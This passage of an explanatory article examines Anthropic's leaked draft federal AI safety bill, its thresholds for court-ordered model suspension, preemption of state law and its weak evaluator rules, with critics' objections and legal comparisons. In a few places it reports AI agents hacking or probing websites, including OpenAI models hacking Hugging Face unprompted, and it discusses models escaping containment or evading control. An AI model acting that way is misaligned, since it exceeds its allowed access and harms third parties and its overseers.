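# Safety advocates, lawmakers and Silicon Valley critics of Anthropic's draft AI bill

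## What the draft bill was and how it became public

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, circulated a draft federal bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models among congressional offices. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce would regulate those models, their developers would have to publish safety plans and accept regular outside evaluation, and a federal court could suspend a model that threatened mass harm. States would lose the power to make their own rules on several of the same subjects. Politico reported on the confidential text on 16 October. Days of criticism followed, much of it from the AI safety community, where Anthropic could normally expect support. Critics in that community called the draft weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI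 safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The draft bill made news because Anthropic is known for favouring AI regulation. Former OpenAI employees founded the company to focus more narrowly on AI safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, and it has campaigned for AI laws ever since. The usual example is SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring frontier developers (the companies that train the most powerful models) to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In February 2026 it also gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour AI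 safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its support for a federal law was therefore expected, but critics thought this draft demanded surprisingly little.

### The document

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest description of the text. The draft is 37 pages long, and a header on each page marks it as a discussion draft, privileged and confidential, and attorney work product. A note says it was last edited on 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53. It has no sponsor, bill number or committee. Section 2, "Findings", is empty, though a bill normally uses that section to set out the problem Congress means to solve. The short title appears in brackets in three versions: "[TBD]", the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance,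 and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act, and the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act of 2026. Penalty amounts, some time limits and the budget figure are also bracketed or blank. The placeholder "[Enforcement Authority]" appears throughout the text, although the definitions section gives that role to Commerce.

Loose ends like these are normal in a discussion draft, which is bill text circulated for comment before any member of Congress introduces it. LawAI, a legal research institute, described an earlier House draft as a way to start conversation and collect feedback. A blank penalty does not mean the drafters wanted none. Still, a draft tends to set the starting point for negotiation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, granted that a company circulates what it is asking for rather than its ideal law, but still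 thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this text "as a template or anchor" as late as September.

Most of the draft bill's ideas had been public for months. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, in which it called on Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to give the government legal authority to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The same day, the company said Congress should not block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026).

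Mowshowitz reproduced at length a public statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework could look like as a bill, so Anthropic translated it into legislative language and shared the result with a small number of congressional offices already working on the subject. He added that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new. His example was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Anthropic's staff were still deciding whether and how to put that into policy language.

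According to Politico's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the federal government imposed export controls on Anthropic over the summer, between June and September, that shut down two of its most advanced models, after hurried phone calls between officials and company executives. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, read the draft as a response to that episode, arguing that a "capricious executive branch" had singled Anthropic out and the company was now looking after itself. This is an inference about motive, but it fits a clause that would bar every federal department, agency or officer other than Commerce from suspending a model. It also fits Cimino's statement that the power to halt a model needs guarding against abuse.

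### Who would have to comply, and with what

The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The total includes operations used after the first training run for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from rewards for good answers) and other substantial changes. For example, a model whose first run took 8 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold if reinforcement learning added another 3 × 10^24. A frontier developer is anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained a frontier model or started to train one.

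SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the draft's, and the model in the example would fall far short of it. Anthropic's lower threshold, which it had also proposed in its June framework, would therefore cover more models than California's. The draft also divides frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. Those above $500 million would have additional duties, while a small company that trains a very large model would be in the lower tier.

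The draft bill would require developers to write safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and managing catastrophic dangers in their models, and the largest developers would have to publish theirs. Developers would also have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within days, and protect whistleblowers. Much of this resembles what SB 53 already requires of companies in California, and the main effect would be to make those requirements national, with a federal department receiving the reports.

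Under the draft, an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would assess a developer's models and safety practices every 180 days. The developer could pay for the assessment. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning an imminent catastrophe of a kind listed in the draft (a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's control, a cyberattack), would have 72 hours from the end of the assessment to tell Commerce. Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, initially for 45 days.

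Even Hashim, who wrote one of the harshest articles on the draft, considered its provisions on security, containment failure and automated AI research meaningful improvements on the rival House bill. The security provisions concern the protocols an AI company uses to protect itself. Containment failure means that a model gets out of the environment where its developer means to keep it. This was a practical concern by October, since the leading AI companies had disclosed a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents hacked or probed websites and platforms. The provisions on automated research deal with AI systems that work on building better AI systems. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next, might arrive in 2027.

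These dangers can arise inside a company before it releases anything, so a law that covered only product launches would catch them late. They are also the dangers Anthropic has written about most urgently. Hashim complained that the draft recognised them but gave the government too little power to act.

### Preemption and the rival House bill

Most of the argument about the draft involves preemption, which means federal law overriding state law on the same matter. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states make stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. Suppose Congress gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident. California could require a report within three days if the federal rule were a floor, but no state could set a shorter deadline if it were a ceiling.

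Anthropic's draft would bar states from going beyond federal requirements on three subjects: public disclosure of risk, third-party evaluation and the reporting of critical incidents. State laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection would stand. Preemption of this kind is common in American law, and Cimino pointed to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents. According to Cimino, the company has held since 2024 that Congress should override state law on AI safety only in return for a very strong federal standard. On this view, states give up some of their power so that the whole country gets better protection than they could have arranged one by one. Critics dispute whether the draft offered enough in return.

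The subject was already contentious in Congress. In 2025 an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal rules in their place, had lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1, as Amodei recalled in a company statement. Anthropic had lobbied against it. President Trump kept pressing for a federal law that would override state rules, but Democrats had turned down some later proposals because they feared the effect on AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger safety laws. That hope is hard to reconcile with a federal ceiling on three of the main things such laws do.

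Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, then called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By LawAI's account, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign on to a bill that preempted state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, was one reason she joined. The June text included independent safety audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and a duty to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption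 of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July, and its number is H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Like Anthropic's draft, it would override some state laws and let the government stop the deployment of risky models, but unlike that draft, it has a sponsor from each party.

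In a third effort, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI safety bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety-minded groups were holding out for a larger government role in reviewing models. When Anthropic's text reached these offices, they were already bargaining over how much power the government should have.

### The leak

Politico based its report of Friday 16 October on a copy of the draft and three anonymous people with knowledge of the effort. It described the main provisions but did not name the lawmakers Anthropic had approached or say whether any of them planned to introduce the draft. Other outlets picked up the story immediately. Reuters published *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) that evening, noting that neither Anthropic nor the Department of Commerce had yet answered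 its questions.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June. The spokesperson added, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." TechCrunch then reported on 20 October that the spokesperson had confirmed the draft was Anthropic's.

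The spokesperson at first defended the text firmly, without calling it an early sketch or disowning any part of it. Presenting it as a faithful version of the framework made its weak points look like company policy. Cimino's later statement, which referred to translating ideas and to offices that had asked for a text, was noticeably softer and came with a promise to revise the wording on preemption.

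By then outsiders could check the text. Mowshowitz published a first analysis on Saturday 17 October, a day after the Politico story. Hashim's article of Monday 19 October linked to a complete copy on a file-sharing site. Late the same day Luis Alberto Montezuma, who posts about data and privacy policy, put all 37 pages on LinkedIn and credited Owen Dahlkamp of Politico Pro with the original report. The spokesperson's confirmation and Cimino's statement leave no real doubt that the draft came from Anthropic. Rijo, working from the LinkedIn copy, treated it as unverified, and had some reason to, since the word "Anthropic" does not appear in it.

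### Main dates and critics

- **4 June 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release the discussion draft that becomes the FRONTIER Act.
- **10 June:** Anthropic publishes the Advanced AI Framework.
- **July:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House.
- **29 September:** Anthropic's draft receives its last recorded edit.
- **16 October:** Politico reports on the draft, and Anthropic defends it as "sensible policies".
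- **17–19 October:** The full text spreads online. Cimino answers the critics and promises new wording on preemption.
- **30 November:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a set of principles for AI legislation.
- **About 6 December:** Amodei calls the draft too broad on preemption.

AI safety advocates say that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Lawmakers, especially Democrats, object to losing state laws that are already in force. Silicon Valley critics are suspicious of Anthropic's broader campaign for regulation. Amodei acknowledged in September that the campaign has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

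## When the government could stop a model

Safety advocates complain that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They object to its rules on blocking orders, the federal court orders that would suspend a model's release or use. Anthropic asked for such a power in its June framework, and the draft creates one. The dispute is over how many conditions would have to be met before anyone could use it.

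### From an evaluator's finding to a court order

The process would normally start when the independent evaluator reports an imminent enumerated risk to the Commerce Department, which it must do within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. An evaluator that noticed such a risk in the first days of a month-long assessment could therefore report it almost four weeks later and still meet the deadline.

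The evaluator's report would not by itself stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether to go to court, and it could do so only in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Hashim pointed out that the department would have to bring its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's report.

Commerce would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from one of the three listed risks: a biological weapon, a model evading control or a cyberattack. The procedure would not cover a model that threatened a billion dollars in damage in some other way, such as by giving bad financial advice that set off a bank run.

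The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, meaning that neither's view would get extra weight because of its expertise. When somebody challenges a decision that an agency has already made, American courts usually defer to the agency on technical matters. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions in its own field. Under the draft, however, Commerce would come to court as one side of a dispute, and judges do not normally defer to one side. The lack of deference could still matter a great deal. If the department's scientists thought that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company's scientists disagreed, a judge with no training in biology would have to decide who was right.

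The judge would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Nobody in the federal government outside the Commerce Department could step in. According to Bot Mutiny, the bar on other departments and officials covers a model's development and internal use (use inside the company that made it) as well as its deployment. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* described Commerce as "the only agency capable of stopping an AI model" under the bill. That somewhat overstates Commerce's power, because it could only ask for a model to be stopped.

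### The same numbers in California law

Cimino said that the threshold in Anthropic's draft came directly from existing standards in California law, and he is right about the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

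California's SB 53 requires a "material" risk, meaning one large enough to matter, while the draft requires an imminent one, meaning that the harm is about to happen. SB 53's list of dangers is also longer. It includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Press accounts of the draft's trigger mention only biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks.

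That list is also shorter than the one in Anthropic's own framework. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI* reported in June that the company wanted the blocking power to cover four kinds of catastrophic risk. The fourth, automated research and development, is not among the grounds for a blocking order that the press reported, though the draft deals with it elsewhere.

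The bigger difference is that SB 53 uses the numbers to define what a company must plan for, while the draft uses them to determine whether a court may act. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether its models could cause a catastrophe of that size and what it does to prevent one. It faces fines if it breaks its own commitments, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill, but the law gives no official the power to halt a model. If the threshold is too high, the worst result is that a company's published plan leaves out a danger that might injure 30 people. Under the draft, Commerce's petition would fail even if the department were certain that a model was about to injure 30 people.

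California's SB 53 uses a 50-person threshold for long-range planning and a lower one for emergencies. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell the authorities within 24 hours, even if only one person might die. Anthropic's draft applied the 50-person threshold to an emergency power.

### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield sells access to a frontier model that earns $40 million a day. An evaluator begins a routine assessment on 1 March. On 10 March it discovers that users can bypass the model's safeguards with a simple trick and get usable instructions for growing and spreading a dangerous virus. The assessment ends on 31 March.

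The case could end before it reaches Commerce. The evaluator has found a dangerous ability and a weak safeguard, but it has no evidence that anyone is trying to make the virus. If it concludes that the danger is serious but not imminent, the 72-hour rule does not apply. If it calls the risk imminent, it has until 3 April, 24 days after the discovery, to tell Commerce, and Larkfield can keep selling the model in the meantime.

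Commerce must now build its own case, and it quickly needs people who can test the model and explain the results to a judge. The draft says that Commerce could petition the court, so officials could also decide not to. They might find the evidence too thin or want to avoid a public fight with a large American company.

The size of the harm would probably be easy to prove in court, since a virus could plainly injure more than 50 people. Biological weapons are also on the list. (If the model had explained how to make a nerve agent, Larkfield could have argued that chemical weapons are not.) Larkfield's lawyers would focus on the word "imminent". They would say that nobody knows of an attacker, that growing a virus takes months and that the company will have fixed the safeguard by next week. All of that could be true of a very dangerous model. Commerce would reply that with millions of users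 someone is bound to try, and that by the time it learned of a plot it might be too late. Both arguments are reasonable, and the judge could not settle the matter by deferring to Commerce's experts.

Even if Commerce wins on that point too, the judge must still consider what the order would do to Larkfield and its customers. Forty-five days without the model would cost the company $1.8 billion in revenue, more than the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under the draft. Hospitals and businesses that rely on the model would suffer as well. Most judges would presumably put a possible epidemic ahead of lost revenue and sign the order, but they would have to weigh that loss first, and Larkfield's lawyers would emphasize it.

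Cimino described the company's aim differently. He wanted Commerce to be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. Larkfield's model fits that description on 10 March. If the draft's legal test used Cimino's words, Commerce would not need to show that an attack was close, and Larkfield would lose most of its defence.

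### Complaints that the thresholds are too high

The thresholds attracted the most mockery. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics called the proposal autocratic, saying it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

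This complaint goes too far, because a threshold for an emergency court order does not make smaller harms legal. Cimino said the threshold would not free companies from liability for the damage they cause. Every emergency power also needs a threshold. The more serious complaint is that this one is so high that the government would have to ignore the kind of warning it is most likely to get.

Mowshowitz cited Hugging Face as an example. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the startup, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the models acted on their own and OpenAI did not intend the hack.

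A hack of this kind would count as a cyberattack under the draft, and perhaps also as a model evading its developer's controls. So TechCrunch was not quite right to suggest, as Bot Mutiny relayed, that the draft's risks were "a little bit far afield" from the agent hacking that worried the industry. The obstacle to stopping a model is the size of the harm. Politico found that none of the incidents the leading companies had disclosed over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

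Commerce could try to get round this, because the draft covers the risk of harm even if nobody has been harmed yet. It could argue that a model that hacks one company unprompted might hack a hospital network or a power grid next. But it would have to show that such an attack was imminent, and a single break-in with limited damage is weak evidence of that. The department might well have to wait for a second, worse incident.

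Mowshowitz said thresholds for AI laws had always been a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thought the objections to high thresholds had always been valid. But in earlier debates, opponents of lower thresholds could describe all sorts of things that a lower number might cover, some of them realistic and some not, and there were no real cases to check them against. Such cases existed after the summer, so a number that California's legislators could just about get passed in 2025 was a poor guide to what Congress might accept in late 2026. Cimino partly agreed, saying that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

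### What the judge has to weigh

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". One of his objections, as Hashim reported it, was that the draft includes an instruction to consider the harm a blocking order would cause, but none to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

Anthropic could answer that the court will already have considered the danger, because Commerce must show an imminent risk of mass injury or enormous damage before a judge reaches the weighing stage. The judge would be unlikely to disregard that risk then. The instruction also doesn't forbid the judge to consider the potential victims.

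Still, Calvin has a good point. A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial, usually compares the harm to each side and considers the public interest. The draft names only the harms that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. When a law lists some considerations and leaves out others, lawyers argue that the omission was deliberate. The instruction also applies only when Commerce has proved everything else, so its only practical use is to give a judge a reason to refuse an order that the evidence supports. Adding half a sentence about the harm of not blocking the model would make the instruction balanced.

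### Whether to stop the model first

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the draft would leave a model available while Commerce prepared its case and the judge considered it. He thinks blocking a model has to mean "take it down first and we argue about it later", because some mistakes with advanced AI, including a permanent loss of human control, cannot be undone. Ordinary regulation weighs harms against benefits and corrects itself over time, which works only if mistakes can still be corrected. He added that the government would probably rely on an evaluator chosen by the developer for all its inside information about the company, so it would seldom have a strong case ready in advance.

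Some simple arithmetic shows when this argument works. Let *p* be the probability that the government is right about a model, *H* the harm that the model would do if it stayed available during the court case, and *C* the cost of stopping it by mistake. Stopping first is the better bet on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In the Larkfield hypothetical, a mistaken suspension might last five days before a judge reversed it, and cost $200 million. If the feared harm is $1 billion, the government should act before a hearing only if it is more than about 17 per cent sure the danger is real. If the harm is $100 billion, it should act at anything above 0.2 per cent. Mowshowitz is thinking of catastrophes at or above the upper end of this range, where waiting for a judge makes little sense. The case for holding a hearing first is much stronger near the draft's own threshold.

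The arithmetic assumes that officials are honest about *p*, and Cimino worries that they might not be. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it should be guarded against abuse, so it made sense for courts to apply a meaningful standard. An official with a grudge could claim that a disaster was likely, and even a five-day suspension can do lasting damage to a company whose customers need a reliable service. Mowshowitz said he took this danger seriously, especially the risk that officials would use the threat of a shutdown as leverage. He wanted a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. Both men accept judicial review, but they disagree about whether the model should be running while the judge decides.

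Some members of Congress have gone further than Mowshowitz. According to Law360, a bipartisan bill introduced after the Hugging Face hack would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Because the bill's test is capability, officials would not have to show that a disaster was close.

### Workplaces, chemicals and mines

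Cimino defended the court procedure, saying Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, much as courts can today with urgent dangers at work or from chemicals. He conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

Cimino's workplace comparison is accurate up to a point. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the main federal law on safety at work, the Secretary of Labor petitions a federal district court to restrain an imminent danger. The department cannot close a workplace on its own, just as Commerce could not suspend a model. But section 13 applies to any danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the normal enforcement process can deal with it, even if the danger is to one worker in an unsupported trench. The court can also issue a temporary restraining order for up to five days without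 giving the employer notice. Mowshowitz said this amounted to taking the thing down and arguing later "with a fig leaf", a reading on which Cimino's example supports Mowshowitz's side.

The chemical comparison is weaker still. Cimino did not name a law, but the obvious candidate is the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency go to court over an imminently hazardous chemical. The act sets no minimum number of victims. Since Congress amended it in 2016, it has defined such a chemical by its risk to health or the environment "without consideration of costs", while Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider those costs.

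Cimino did not mention the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act, under which an inspector who finds an imminent danger must immediately order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except those needed to deal with it. The operator can challenge the order afterwards. Congress has used both approaches to workplace danger, and it chose to let inspectors act first in an industry where accidents can kill dozens of people at once. A frontier model that could cause a catastrophe is more like a mine than an ordinary workplace.

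All three laws let officials act on a threat to a few people, without waiting until more than 50 are at risk.

### What the government did in June

The government has already shown that it can stop a frontier model without the draft bill. On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure that it complied. LawAI considered the order to be, in practice, a mandate to withdraw Fable 5 from the public, and connected it to the administration's concern about what Mythos could do in cyberattacks.

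Commerce used export controls, which govern the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It did not need an evaluator's report or a judge's permission, and it did not have to show that 50 people were in danger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had effectively forced major AI models to shut down without public explanation. The models came back on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

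Whether the order was lawful is a separate question. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched rules on technology transfer to cover people who merely used an AI model. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to act first, thought the method was terrible. He said it had permanently damaged relations with American allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He saw this as a reason to write a proper procedure into law, so that officials would not have to improvise again.

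### Whether existing law is stronger

The June order is relevant to Calvin's other objection, that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict the development of a frontier model. This objection is surprising because the draft creates a new blocking power. Whether Calvin is right depends on which existing powers the draft would remove.

Calvin's argument concerns the states. Hashim reported that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. At present, a state attorney general could ask a state court for an injunction under general doctrines such as public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the community. Those doctrines do not require 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. The state might not win such a case against an AI model that had not yet hurt anyone, but the draft would remove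 the option. Cimino replied that the text preserves state common law on liability, but this only partly answers the concern, because liability usually means paying for damage after it has happened, and an injunction is meant to prevent it.

The draft's effect on federal power is less clear. SB 53 and laws like it give federal officials no powers, and no federal statute expressly lets Commerce ask a court to suspend an American model because it is dangerous to Americans. The draft would add that power, but it might take away the method used in June. Cimino said that the procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". His statement is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on any other department, agency or officer suspending a model, at least if "suspend" has its ordinary meaning.

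Government lawyers could argue on two grounds that the ban does not cover an order like the one in June. The ban applies to agencies other than Commerce, which issued that order. The order also restricted who could use the models and did not formally suspend them, even though Anthropic had to switch them off. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably answer that when Congress sets out a detailed procedure for stopping models, a department should not get the same result another way. Courts often prefer a specific law to a general one for this reason. Cimino's assurance would be dependable if the bill stated clearly that export controls still apply, even when they take a model offline.

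Calvin's claim is therefore probably right about the state courts. It is right about federal power only if the draft would prevent another order like the one in June, but Cimino says it would not. The draft would help a federal official who wanted to stop a model lawfully and had good evidence of an imminent catastrophe. If the evidence showed a serious danger short of that, the draft would not help the official and might leave them worse off.

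### Whether Anthropic was protecting itself

The June order also explains why critics suspected Anthropic's motives. By the autumn the company had fought the administration more than once. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, and the government had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. A district court temporarily blocked both measures, finding them likely unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The export controls followed. This history gave Anthropic good reason to want an independent judge between itself and the executive branch, which the draft would provide.

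Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, thought the company feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. A separate negotiation gives this view some support. Sources told Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate deal on hold, and that the company had objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power. But according to the same report, as relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Anthropic also pushed for companies to disclose their risks publicly, which a company would not do if it simply wanted to avoid regulation.

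It is also not selfish to worry about arbitrary shutdowns. The June order came without a public explanation, and any developer could receive the next one, justified or not. Anthropic had also called for the government to have the power to block models before that order, and the draft would apply to Anthropic's own models.

But the fear of abuse explains only some of the draft. An independent judge who owes officials no deference protects a company from a dishonest petition, and so does a rule against other agencies acting on their own. The requirement of an imminent catastrophe, the 50-person threshold and the instruction to count the developer's losses would defeat an honest petition just as easily as a dishonest one. Anthropic could drop or soften those three provisions and still have a judge to protect it from a hostile administration.

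## Who would check the models

The Commerce Department would normally learn of a dangerous model from an independent evaluator, so its power to have the model blocked would depend heavily on how good the evaluators were. The draft sets almost no conditions on who could be an evaluator.

An organisation that wanted to evaluate frontier models would register with the Commerce Department and certify itself. It would not need a licence, and Hashim found no standards in the draft that it would have to meet. The developer would choose the evaluator and could pay it, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", a phrase Bot Mutiny quoted from Politico.

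The evaluator would examine models and safety practices only every 180 days, so a company that released a new model a month after one assessment could sell it for about five months before the next was due. A Massachusetts proposal would shorten the interval to four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Press accounts of the draft describe only one report that the evaluator must make to the government, a 72-hour warning when one of the risks listed in the draft is imminent. A finding that a company's safety tests were too easy, or that its staff ignored their own safety plan, would not normally require that warning.

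In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a "qualified" evaluator to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. It also called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access. The draft left out those standards.

### Bullock's objection

Hashim quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who objected that without licences or standards, evaluators would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

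For example, Larkfield, the hypothetical company with the $40-million-a-day model, might have offers from two registered evaluators, either of which would satisfy the law. One wants twelve weeks, access to internal records and interviews with staff, and charges $6 million. The other would run a standard set of tests in two weeks for $800,000. The more thorough evaluation would also take more of Larkfield's engineers' time, and it is more likely to find something that leads to a 45-day suspension. Most of the benefit would go to the public, who have no say in the choice. If Larkfield considers only its own costs, it will choose the cheaper evaluation.

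The thorough evaluator must then either lose work to less rigorous firms or offer a lighter service too, which leaves the market with one fewer thorough evaluator. Customers usually reject a shoddy product, but here the customer is the company being evaluated, and it may prefer a shoddy evaluation.

The ban on payment by results does little to prevent this, because it protects only the evaluator's current fee. If the cheap evaluator discovers that Larkfield's model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it gets its $800,000 whatever it writes in the report. But two assessments a year for another five years would bring in $8 million, and Larkfield may well hire someone else if the report causes trouble.

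Bullock's "inevitably" is still too strong. Some developers want to know what is wrong with their models, and customers may trust a respected evaluator more than an unknown one. Nonprofits such as METR, whose evaluators have employee-like access at Anthropic, also have less reason to compete on price. But a company with good motives would hire a good evaluator without any law. The law matters most for a company that would rather not hire a good evaluator, and the draft would let that company hire almost anyone.

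### Auditors in other industries

The best evidence on Bullock's argument comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment with the state regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the normal arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke. The economists' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

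The experiment changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. It assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants polluted less.

This strongly supports Bullock's account of the incentives, but it weakens the case for licences as the solution. Gujarat's auditors needed certification from the regulator, but this did not keep them honest while the factories chose and paid them.

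American accounting had a similar experience. Arthur Andersen was a licensed firm, subject to detailed accounting standards, when it approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and punish bad ones. Companies still pay their own auditors, which suggests that the arrangement can be tolerable when somebody checks the auditors' work. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have no standards for checking the work of AI auditors.

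The evidence from AI is thinner, because evaluations have mostly been voluntary. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers only from 2028, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They found that frontier companies largely control what outsiders test, who tests, who pays and what the public sees. They also cited reports that developers had restricted evaluators' access and set them extremely short deadlines. So developers already have the bargaining power that Bullock's argument requires. It is harder to say whether evaluators would respond by undercutting one another, since there is no crowded market of evaluators yet.

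### What independence requires

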